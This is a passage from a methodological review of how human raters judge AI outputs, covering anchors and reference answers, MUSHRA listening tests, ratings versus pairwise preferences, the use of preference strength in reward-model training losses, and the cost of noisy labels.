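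The two sets of anchors led to different scores and a different order of texts. If the anchors had only made raters harsher or more lenient, the order would have stayed the same. The anchors may have drawn raters' attention to different qualities. For example, if the best anchor stands out for its vivid detail, raters may reward detail, while an anchor by an older pupil may lead them to reward well-structured sentences. Osborn Popp and colleagues assume that the anchors caused the difference, not the severity of the two groups of raters.

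Raters who use the same anchors can therefore agree closely with each other and still order the texts differently from raters who use another set. A reliability coefficient from one set of anchors can't show this. To check for it, a developer could have two groups of similar raters score the same outputs, give each group different anchors for the same levels, and compare the average scores and the order of the outputs. If the orders differ by more than the raters' ordinary inconsistency would explain, the scores depend partly on the choice of anchors.

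If scores fall after a developer replaces old exemplars with better answers from a newer model, the outputs may be worse or raters may be applying a higher standard. Keeping the old exemplars for part of each new batch would help the developer tell these explanations apart.

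## What happens when raters judge AI outputs beside a reference?

Most of the evidence on exemplars comes from school writing. Researchers who evaluate AI outputs have rarely built a scale of exemplars, but they often show raters a single reference, usually something a person made, and ask how the AI outputs compare with it. Unlike an anchor, a reference has no measured place on a scale. Researchers often assume that it is excellent, but that assumption has become less safe as AI outputs have improved.

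### Rating sentences against a fixed one

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, tested references on short texts by three systems that turn a list of facts into prose. They took 100 texts from each system and had three crowd workers judge each text with each of three methods:

- On a Likert scale, workers gave each text a score on a six-point scale.
- In magnitude estimation, workers saw a reference sentence with a number attached and gave each text a number relative to it. If the reference had 100 points, a text that seemed twice as good would get 200 and one that seemed half as good would get 50.
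- In rank-based magnitude estimation, or RankME, workers also used the reference but ranked the systems' texts against one another as well.

Workers judged how natural each text was, how much of the required information it gave and how good it was overall. In one set-up they answered all three questions in a single task. In the other, each question was a separate task, and workers who judged naturalness didn't see the list of facts.

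| Agreement between workers (ICC) | Likert | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, separate task | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Quality, separate task | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Information, separate task | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Naturalness, single task | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Quality, single task | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Information, single task | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

With separate tasks, workers agreed more when they had a reference, and more still when they also ranked the texts. The first improvement could come from the reference or from the scale, because magnitude estimation adds a reference and also replaces the Likert scale's six fixed points with a continuous scale. The second improvement, between 0.03 and 0.15, is easier to interpret, since magnitude estimation and RankME both use a reference and a continuous scale, and only RankME asks for a ranking.

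Asking the questions separately often affected agreement more than the choice of rating method did. With RankME, workers' agreement on quality was 0.10 when they answered everything at once and 0.68 when quality had its own task. With a single task, the Likert scale had the highest agreement on information.

*Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports a much larger use of RankME, in a competition between text-generating systems. Workers ranked five texts at a time, with ties allowed, from 20 systems and a baseline (*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, 2019). The organisers collected 4,239 rankings for naturalness, which amount to over 42,000 comparisons because each ranking of five texts contains ten pairs. They identified a clear winner, but the rankings couldn't reliably separate 13 of the other systems from one another.

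### Human stories beside machine stories

A reference can change the average scores without making raters agree. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, took 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with one story by a person and one by GPT-2, an early language model. The stories were at most 150 words long, and three crowd workers rated each one from 1 to 5. Some workers saw only human stories, some only GPT-2 stories, and others both stories for a prompt side by side. The researchers ran the human-only version on three days.

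| Average rating | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories alone | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| GPT-2 stories alone | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Human stories, side by side | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 stories, side by side | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |

When workers saw only one kind of story, they scored GPT-2's stories almost the same as human-written ones. When they saw the two side by side, they rated GPT-2's stories clearly lower on everything except grammar. GPT-2's relevance score fell by 0.74, while the human stories' score fell by only about 0.14 from its average over the three days. Seeing a story that followed the prompt probably made it obvious when the other one didn't.

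Individual workers still disagreed when they saw the stories side by side. Krippendorff's alpha for the relevance of GPT-2's stories was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when workers saw them alone. The average ratings for GPT-2 and human stories could still be told apart because each average combines 600 ratings, so its standard error is only about 0.05. Alpha also understates agreement here, because Karpinska and colleagues calculated it separately for each kind of story, which leaves out any agreement that the human story was better. Pooling the two kinds would raise alpha for relevance to roughly 0.21, which is still low. The side-by-side ratings are therefore good enough to compare GPT-2 with human writers, but a reward model trained on single ratings would fit mostly noise.

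Some of the noise came from workers who barely read the stories, and a reference can't help raters who don't read it. On average, 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task.

Better raters made more difference than the reference did. Three English teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, all the GPT-2 stories. For relevance, they gave the human stories 3.82 and the GPT-2 stories 2.54, and their agreement on the GPT-2 scores was 0.54 (alpha). They cost only about 30% more than the crowd workers. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most crowd workers rated only one or two. By the time they reached the GPT-2 stories, they could compare them with the 200 human stories they remembered. Even so, they thought seeing both kinds together would have made the task easier.

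### Teaching raters with examples

Another approach is to show raters some examples before they start. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowd workers whether a person or a machine had written each of five texts. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes, and the machine was GPT-3, a model from 2020. Without training, workers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on new workers, with 130 people for each kind of training and text:

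- Instructions told workers which features to look for, such as repetition, and which to ignore, such as spelling.
- With examples, workers guessed the source of three practice texts and then saw the right answer with an explanation.
- With pairs, workers saw each practice text beside one from the other source and guessed which was the machine's.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers marked "definitely" |
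|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 65% |
| Pairs | 53% | 53% |

Only the improvement from examples was statistically significant, and it was not significant for any one kind of text. Examples did shift workers' attention toward content, which rose from 25% to 50% of their comments, while fewer comments were about grammar and style. But workers' confidence rose by about 14 percentage points, while their accuracy rose by only 5. Agreement between workers stayed very low, with an alpha of at most 0.11, and the group with the highest alpha was right exactly half the time.

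This is only indirect evidence about exemplars for rating quality. Three texts can't show everything that distinguishes human from machine writing, whereas exemplars for rating only have to show what a score of 2 or 4 looks like. The workers also saw the examples only before the task, not while judging. Still, the result is a reason not to take raters' confidence as a sign that exemplars have worked.

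### How a MUSHRA test works

Audio researchers have used references in a more systematic way for decades. Their best-known method is MUSHRA, short for "Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor". Engineers developed it to test codecs, the software that compresses sound. Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, describe the standard procedure:

1. The listener can play a high-quality recording that the screen labels as the reference. Recordings last about ten seconds.
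2. The same screen offers several unlabelled clips in random order. Most come from the systems under test. One is an exact copy of the reference, known as the hidden reference, and at least one is a deliberately degraded clip, the anchor.
3. The listener switches between the clips and scores each one from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent).
4. The researchers exclude any listener who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of screens.

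The hidden reference is an attention check because its correct score is known, and the anchor gives listeners an example of audio that should score much lower. Researchers usually make the anchor by removing the high frequencies from the reference, which makes it sound muffled.

This makes sense for codecs. A codec is supposed to reproduce the original exactly, so any audible difference is a fault, and nothing can be better than the reference. Synthetic speech is different because two speakers, human or machine, can read a sentence aloud with different rhythm and intonation and both read it well.

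### When good speech differs from the recording

Varadhan and colleagues tested whether listeners mark synthetic speech down for such differences. They trained three text-to-speech systems in Hindi and Tamil, generated 100 sentences with each, and ran a standard MUSHRA test with 113 Hindi and 100 Tamil listeners. In a second version, 102 other Hindi listeners and 97 other Tamil listeners scored the same clips without a labelled reference, but the human recording was still among the unlabelled clips. As a check, 15 listeners per language compared each system's speech directly with the human recording, without knowing which was which, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better).

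| | Score with labelled reference | Score without labelled reference | Blind comparison with the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, human recording | 84.2 | 76.4 | – |
| Hindi, best system | 67.7 | 68.8 | −0.10 |
| Tamil, human recording | 85.2 | 78.7 | – |
| Tamil, best system | 71.4 | 76.6 | +0.24 |

In the blind comparison, Tamil listeners slightly preferred the best system to the human recording, and Hindi listeners rated the two almost equally. Yet in the standard test, the recording scored 14 points higher than the best system in Tamil and 17 points higher in Hindi. Without the label, the gaps shrank to 2 and 8 points. Varadhan and colleagues call this reference-matching bias, because listeners seem to score how closely a clip matches the reference instead of how good it sounds.

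In Hindi, almost all of the change came from the recording, which lost 8 points without the label, while the best system gained only 1. This suggests that the label helped listeners recognise the hidden copy and give it the high score they thought it should have. In Tamil, the best system also gained 5 points, so listeners do seem to have penalised good speech for being different from the recording. Each version had different listeners, so some of the change may reflect who took part.

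The anchor, a muffled recording, is supposed to be clearly worse, but in Hindi it scored 70.8, higher than all three systems. It kept the speaker's intonation, so it still resembled the reference. Listeners may again have been matching to the reference, or they may have cared more about natural intonation than clear sound.

The rule for excluding listeners is also risky when a system can beat the recording, because a listener who prefers the synthetic voice will score the hidden reference lower and be treated as careless. As Varadhan and colleagues made the rule stricter, the recording's average score rose and the systems' average scores fell, though the systems' ranking stayed the same.

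Listeners also disagreed about what to listen for. In another version, 20 listeners per language filled in a score sheet, counting mispronunciations, odd pauses, skipped words and other faults, and rating liveliness, rhythm and voice quality. A formula turned their answers into a score. The standard deviation of the scores fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. A formula can lower the standard deviation just by compressing all the scores, so it is better to compare the spread with the differences between systems. The gap between the best and worst systems grew from 0.16 to 0.25 standard deviations in Hindi and from 0.34 to 0.88 in Tamil, so the score sheets did make the systems easier to tell apart.

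There is little evidence on how references affect the labels used to train audio models. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, reviewed about 500 papers and found only 30 that trained audio models on preferences. Citing earlier studies, they write that raters agree more on "reference-based" labels than on labels for single clips. But they use the term for any judgment made with another clip at hand, including an ordinary pairwise preference. Their review therefore supports comparing clips but doesn't show that a fixed reference adds anything.

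### A reference answer that defines the top score

For written answers, researchers sometimes attach the reference to a point on the scale. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, using answers from 31 language models to 90 questions about Korean culture and society. Two people rated each answer from 1 to 5. The 15 raters were native speakers, and five were also authors of the study. All the raters had half an hour of training, a scoring rubric and a reference answer that represented a 5.

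The raters gave the same score 52.2% of the time, scores one point apart 30.7% of the time, and scores at least two points apart the remaining 17.1% of the time. If raters used all five scores equally often, chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.40. Son and colleagues excluded answers with large disagreements from their dataset, so the published labels look more consistent than the raters were.

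Raters agreed most on the worst answers and least on the best ones, even though the reference defined the top score. A likely reason is that good answers can be good in different ways. If a question asks for ideas to address Korea's low birth rate, an answer that proposes different measures from the reference may deserve a 5 or a 4, and raters can't tell which from the reference. A poor answer is easier to recognise. The reference also doesn't show where a 2 ends and a 3 begins, so raters would need exemplars at those levels.

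Every rater had the reference, so the study can't show whether agreement would have been lower without it. The references were also drafted by GPT-4 and then corrected by the authors, and a version of GPT-4 was among the 31 models. Raters who looked for similarity to the reference could have favoured that version's answers.

### Professionals' work as the reference

Two benchmarks from 2025 compare AI outputs with professionals' work on the same tasks. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in the occupation see the professional's work and the AI's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. This avoids the main problem with MUSHRA, because nobody tells the experts which version to treat as the standard. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.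 Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, about as often as the experts who compared AI research reports in the study mentioned earlier.

The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Evaluators look at the client's brief and the freelancer's work, then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best AI agent passed on only 2.5% of projects. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time, so the high agreement doesn't mean that they were more reliable than GDPval's experts. Outputs close to the freelancer's level would be a harder test of the evaluators' judgment.

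AI models have become much stronger since those first results, which makes the pass rates out of date and changes what a comparison with a professional can measure.

### What a human reference can still measure

Like any anchor, a reference works best for telling apart models that are about as good as it is. Suppose one model beats the professional 50% of the time and another 63% of the time. A developer needs about 220 comparisons per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If both models improve by the same amount on the Bradley–Terry scale until the weaker one wins 95% of the time, the stronger one wins 97%, and detecting the difference takes about 1,500 comparisons per model. At that point, comparing the two models directly is better.

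A developer can still use a professional's work as a fixed reference to track progress over several years, as long as the raters' standards don't change. The reference can also serve as a threshold. If a client only wants to know whether an AI's work is at least as good as a freelancer's, they can still learn this from a score far above the threshold.

A reference can also help people check facts and notice omissions, even if it isn't the best answer. Some evidence for this comes from language models that act as judges. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,752 pairs of AI answers and had four people choose the better answer in each pair without seeing a reference. It then had four judge models choose, with and without a human-written answer in the prompt, and measured how often each model matched the majority of the people.

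| Judge model | Without human answer | With human answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| Smallest Llama 3.1 model | 58.7% | 56.8% |

All but the smallest judge did slightly better with the human answer, even though the judges strongly preferred AI answers when they compared the two directly. The human answers helped most where an answer is easy to verify. For questions about a given text, Llama 70B's agreement with people rose from 64.8% to 73.0%. For brainstorming it fell from 65.3% to 62.5%, perhaps because there are many good ideas that the human writer didn't have.

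A human answer to "Why is the sky blue?" could remind raters that air scatters blue light more than red, but it would help them less in deciding whether three sentences are better than three paragraphs.

### Agreeing about similarity

Another experiment with judge models shows how much a reference can increase agreement between judges, and what they may be agreeing about. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had asked for advice on Reddit. They wanted to know which AI replies took the same approach as a human reply, such as comforting or challenging the person. Two judge models evaluated six AI replies to each of 300 posts.

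In one method, the judges scored every reply separately, including the human one, and the researchers calculated the differences. In the other, the judges compared each AI reply directly with the human reply. With separate scores, the two judges agreed 74.6% of the time on which of two AI replies was closer to the human one, and the correlation between their judgments was 0.36. With direct comparisons, agreement rose to 87.7% and the correlation to 0.71. Each direct comparison combined two passes with the replies in opposite orders, which reduces noise by itself. But by the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging two separate scores would only raise the correlation from 0.36 to 0.53, so the extra pass probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

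Human raters may not respond to a reference in the same way. The judges were also measuring closeness to the human reply, not the quality of the advice. When they scored quality separately, without a reference, their judgments already correlated at 0.59.

The same distinction matters for human raters. A reference gives them all the same thing to match, so they will probably agree more about how similar an output is to it. That agreement means better labels when the developer wants similarity, as with a codec or a cloned voice. But when the developer wants to know which answer is best, raters can become more consistent by judging similarity instead of quality, as the MUSHRA listeners may have done.

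### Four distortions and how to reduce them

Raters may treat a reference's surface features as part of the standard. If the only good exemplar for the blue sky question is short and friendly, an equally good answer in a neutral tone may lose points. Hiding which output is the reference reduces this problem, but raters then can't learn the standard from it. When raters need to learn the standard, developers can show them two or three equally good references that differ in length and style, with notes on what makes them good. The references should also suit the task, since raters of school letters had trouble using benchmarks from another genre.

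The first example raters see can have too much influence on their later ratings. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study had to readjust their standards when they moved from human stories to GPT-2's, and they might have been stricter or more lenient if they had started with GPT-2. None of the experiments in this section varied which exemplar raters saw first, so the size of the effect is unknown. A cautious developer can show exemplars of varying quality before the first rating, vary their order between raters, and treat the first 10 to 20 ratings as practice.

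Raters also tend to stretch the scale to fit whatever they are shown. If all the answers are poor, the best of them may get a 5. This may be why GPT-2's stories scored nearly as well as human ones when workers saw only one kind. Varadhan and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found the same tendency in ordinary speech ratings, but they saw little of it in their own MUSHRA test. When they added a fourth system that was better than the other three, the others' scores moved by less than 2 points. In Tamil they used an extremely poor anchor, which scored 20, and the systems still didn't get especially high scores. The labelled reference may have kept raters from stretching the scale. If so, removing the label to prevent matching could make the stretching worse. Keeping low, middle and high exemplars on screen should help, and the developer can repeat a few old outputs in every batch to check whether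 their scores have changed.

If the reference defines the top score, such as 5 out of 5, a rater who thinks an answer is better than the reference can't record that. The blind speech comparison avoided this by putting the recording at zero, with equal room above and below. Magnitude estimation has no upper limit, though people may differ in what they mean by "twice as good". With an ordinary scale, the developer can give the reference a 3 or a 4, or add an option for answers better than the reference. As models improve, the top exemplars will need replacing, and linking items can connect the new scale to the old one.

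### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters to absolute ratings, pairwise preferences and anchored comparisons of the same AI outputs. Novikova and colleagues come closest, because they used three methods on the same texts. But none of their groups chose between two texts, and they don't report assigning workers to methods at random. Their reference was also a single sentence with an arbitrary number, not an anchor with a measured position. Karpinska and colleagues compared ratings made with and without a human story but never asked workers to choose. Varadhan and colleagues used both ratings and blind comparisons, but had far fewer listeners for the comparisons.

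The missing experiment would need to score all three groups on the same measure, such as how well each group's final scores predict the judgments of a separate panel of experts, and give each group the same amount of paid time. A fourth group that gives absolute ratings after studying the anchors would show whether raters have to compare each output with an anchor or only need to learn the standard. Until someone runs this experiment, the case for anchored comparisons of AI outputs rests on studies of school writing, statistical theory and experiments that changed several things at once.

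## Do more reliable labels train better models, and are they right?

Developers pay for labels to train models, so a format that raises agreement is only worth having if the models improve too. The choice of format could matter a lot if ratings and preferences favour different answers. In an early experiment on models that newer ones have long surpassed, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023, *Peering Through Preferences*) found that preferences derived from ratings disagreed with direct preferences more often than they agreed.

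### Why ratings and choices disagreed

The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Thirteen crowd workers rated 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the labels of three. They turned the ratings into preferences by counting the answer with the higher rating as the winner and equal ratings as a tie.

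| Verdict from ratings and verdict from direct comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer preferred | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 14.2% |

The verdicts differed on 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, but the detailed results give that figure for GPT-3.5, a language model that labelled 42,000 pairs in both formats.) In three-quarters of the disagreements, only one format produced a tie. Ties were common in the ratings because about 80% of answers received one of the three scores above 4. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer 66% of the time.

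Close answers also contributed to the disagreement between the formats. The average gap in ratings was 1.28 points when the formats picked opposite winners and 1.58 points when they agreed.

The two formats also had different raters, who would have disagreed somewhat anyway. In a separate check, Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1%, so changing the format made little more difference than changing the person. The comparison is imperfect, because two groups of three should agree more often than one person and a group. Still, most of the 59.4% probably comes from ties and ordinary disagreement between raters.

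A few cases suggest that people look for different things when they compare answers than when they rate them separately. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules that neither answer followed. Two of the three workers who compared the answers chose the second, one of them because the first was "kind of boring". Workers who rated the answers separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, mostly because the second broke more rules.

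### Which format trained the better chatbot?

Bansal and colleagues had too few human labels to train on, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest for each prompt. People then judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by choosing between the two or by rating each one.

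| Gain in win rate over a random Alpaca answer | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| People chose between answers | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| People rated each answer | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

In each evaluation format, the reward model trained on that format had the higher win rate. When human evaluators rated the answers, though, the ratings model led by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. The reversal was much clearer when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator and the reward models were built on a different network. When GPT-3.5 rated the answers, the win rates were 47.7% for the ratings model and 42.0% for the choices model. When it chose between answers, they were 43.9% and 47.3%. GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5's habits in one format and then benefited from the same habits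 in the evaluation.

The training loss doesn't explain the reversal. When the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained on them with the same loss they used for the choices, the reward model trained on each format still did better when tested on that format. A developer who trains and tests with preferences may therefore overestimate the improvement. Kreutzer and colleagues avoided this problem in their translation experiment by testing with an automatic measure, and ratings had a slight advantage.

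Nobody seems to have repeated Bansal and colleagues' comparison using human raters and current models. The closest substitute is a larger dataset in which the same people gave both kinds of label.

### The same raters, both kinds of label

For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had annotators score two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities. The annotators then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Most pairs had at least three annotators.

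The combined preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, a much closer match than in Bansal and colleagues' data. An annotator who has just given two answers a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to prefer the one scored 2. But the preferences added information beyond the scores, because annotators consistently favoured one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

Agreement on the raw preferences was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were more than two steps apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. These later figures are weak evidence of how reliable the annotators were. If five people chose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three would always agree, so keeping the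 three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement from random data.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of label, starting from the same language model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

| Training labels | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
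| Preferences, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences with strength as a weight | 93.7 |

They concluded that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in the labels. The 0.3-point difference between ratings and the best preference model is too small to favour either. Using both kinds of label worked best, which supports asking annotators for both when they have already read the answers.

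RewardBench has weaknesses as a test. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) stopped using it in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a follow-up with over 40,000 pairs, partly because some of the benchmark's correct and incorrect answers to maths problems are formatted differently, so a reward model can pick the right answer from formatting alone.

Differences between reward models also shrink or disappear once a developer uses the labels to train a chatbot. Wang and colleagues trained three chatbots with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit preferences without a separate reward model. One used only the direction of each preference, one also used its strength as a margin, and one also used its strength as a weight. On Arena Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult prompts, the three chatbots scored between 52.6 and 52.9. Reinforcement learning with the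 best reward model scored 58.6 with one algorithm and 85.0 with another, so the choice of algorithm mattered far more than how training used preference strength.

### How strength enters the loss

Let Δ be the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other answer, and let m be 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The three losses for one pair are

direction only: ln(1 + e^−Δ)

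margin: ln(1 + e^−(Δ − m))

weight: m · ln(1 + e^−Δ)

Suppose Δ is 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31 however strong the rater's preference is. If the rater said "slightly better", the margin loss is 0.69 and the weighted loss is 0.31. If the rater said "much better", the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. In the "much better" case, the margin pushes the rewards apart until the gap is well above 3, whereas the weight only makes the pair count as if it appeared three times in the data.

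Weights can change the result when labels conflict. If two raters call A much better than B and one calls B slightly better than A, counting the labels equally gives a ratio of 2 to 1 and a gap of ln 2, or 0.69. With weights, the ratio is 6 to 1 and the gap is ln 6, or 1.79.

Meta used the margin in Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because it helped less and less as the company scaled up its data. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers still keep only which response was preferred, not how strongly.

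Using 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is the same size as the next one. Some recent methods still start with these numbers. For example, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies the number by an adjustable constant. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead uses ordinal regression, a standard method for categories that have an order but no fixed distances between them. Here, a label of "better" means that the gap in rewards falls between two cut-off points.

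### Why choices cannot show how much better an answer is

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that a developer needs to know the size of an improvement as well as its direction. Suppose one prompt asks how much of a medicine a small child can safely take, and another asks why the sky is blue. Model 1 gives the correct dose but explains the sky in jargon. Model 2 explains the sky clearly but gives a dangerous dose. Raters who compare the answers prefer Model 1 on the first prompt and Model 2 on the second, so each model has one win.

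Most developers would choose Model 1. But a developer whose app blocks medical questions might choose Model 2, even though both kinds of developer agree on which answer to each prompt is better. Their preference data are therefore identical, so any training method that uses only these data must select the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no algorithm that uses only choices can select the preferred model for every possible set of priorities.

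Collecting more choices on the same pairs doesn't help. Nearly everyone would reject both the dangerous dose and, in a separate pair, a copy of an answer with one obvious spelling mistake added, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two pairs equally large score gaps.

The problem disappears if training can improve every answer at once, but often it can't. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with.

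To measure how much better one answer was than another, the researchers asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The labellers gave more than 25,000 amounts, all hypothetical. Naming an amount made each judgment take about 6% to 10% longer. The researchers divided each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation, then trained a model so that the differences in reward between answers matched these scaled amounts.

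In one test, labellers chose between two simplified models that differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts selected the model that the labeller preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. This shows that amounts contain useful information. But the same labellers supplied both the amounts and the final verdict, so they may have chosen a model by roughly adding up the amounts.

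The benefit was smaller with real chatbots. On new pairs, the model trained on amounts and the model trained on choices favoured the answer that people preferred about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When larger amounts counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on choices did better on pairs that differed only in style (66.7% against 55.6%), so more of its training seems to have gone into learning style.

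### Are judgments of size too noisy?

Researchers have mostly avoided asking people how much better one answer is than another, because they expected the numbers to be noisy, hard to give and different from person to person. Whitfill and Slocum respond that money is a familiar scale and that people are still comparing two answers. They found that a model trained on amounts of money predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. That comparison favours amounts, because only the first model had learned to predict in those units. Their checks don't show whether two labellers would name similar amounts for the same pair.

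There is good evidence that people use strength scales differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators hired by one company mostly answered "better", while those hired by another, who judged answers in languages other than English, more often answered "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their annotators differently, although the prompts also differed. If a developer uses these strengths as margins, the first company's annotators have more influence on the reward model. Like severity, this habit would not have affected the labels if annotators had only chosen the better answer.

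Magnitudes can be useful even when they are noisy. In the earlier calculation for nearly equal items, a choice carried 64% as much information as a numerical estimate of the same difference with the same noise, so the estimate remains more informative until its noise has about 1.57 times the variance of the choice's noise. A developer can also discard the numbers and keep the direction, so the main risk is that thinking about size takes extra time or makes people choose less carefully.

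*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers how strongly a rater prefers an answer, instead of asking, from signs such as how quickly they chose, since fast choices tend to be clear ones. Because some people read faster than others, the method uses only the order of response times within one rater's comparisons. It ranks those comparisons from fastest to slowest, adds an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero at the bottom, and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times may be less informative, since a rater can also be quick because an answer is short or because they aren't reading it.

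### Comparing answers to different prompts

Another way to measure strength is to ask which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, developed a training method for such labels. If a rater says that the safe dose beats the dangerous one by more than the clear explanation beats the jargon, then

r(safe dose) − r(dangerous dose) > r(clear) − r(jargon)

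The method uses the current gap on the right as the margin for the pair on the left, so it can compare improvements across prompts without asking anyone to give a number.

When Chittepu and colleagues derived the labels from scores in an existing dataset, one version of their method identified the better answer about 8 percentage points more often than the nearest alternative. Another version wrote better answers but was less accurate at identifying the better answer. When a language model supplied the labels, only the written answers improved. All the labels came from language models, so the experiments don't show whether people can make these judgments reliably. A human rater would also have to read four answers.

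*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a rare test of comparisons across prompts with human experts. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals that a language model had written in response to 45 prompts, on a scale from 1 (comparable to a typical language model's output) to 5 (comparable to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher). When one confident researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart, other researchers' scores put them in the same order in 83% of pairs from the same prompt and 79% of pairs from different prompts.

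Fewer than 20 pairs came from the same prompt, so the 4-point difference is uncertain. The 79% result is more useful because it suggests that experts can apply one scale to answers that nobody compared directly, at least when the answers are all of the same kind and the gaps are large. The descriptions of 1 and 5 served as rough verbal anchors, and real proposals at each level might have helped more.

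Shared anchors would also make a reward model's scores easier to use. Wang and colleagues' best preference-based model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, which were meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. Their rating-based model gave scores close to the 0-to-4 range of its training data, so a developer could discard every answer below 2. Anchored comparisons could combine such a fixed scale with the finer distinctions that preferences provide, though none of these experiments tested that combination.

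But a scale of quality wouldn't be enough to choose between the two models. An excellent explanation of the sky and a correct dose might both deserve a 5, although getting the dose wrong does far more harm. The anchors for that choice have to represent how much an improvement matters, for instance from fixing a typo to preventing an injury.

### What noisy labels cost

Suppose every pair has one better answer and each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability ε. These errors shrink any pattern in the labels to 1 − 2ε times its true size. A developer then needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect a weak pattern as well as with error-free labels.

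| Each rater's error rate | Agreement between two raters | Labels needed to replace one error-free label | Error rate of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 | 3% |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 | 10% |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 | 22% |
| 40% | 52% | 25 | 35% |

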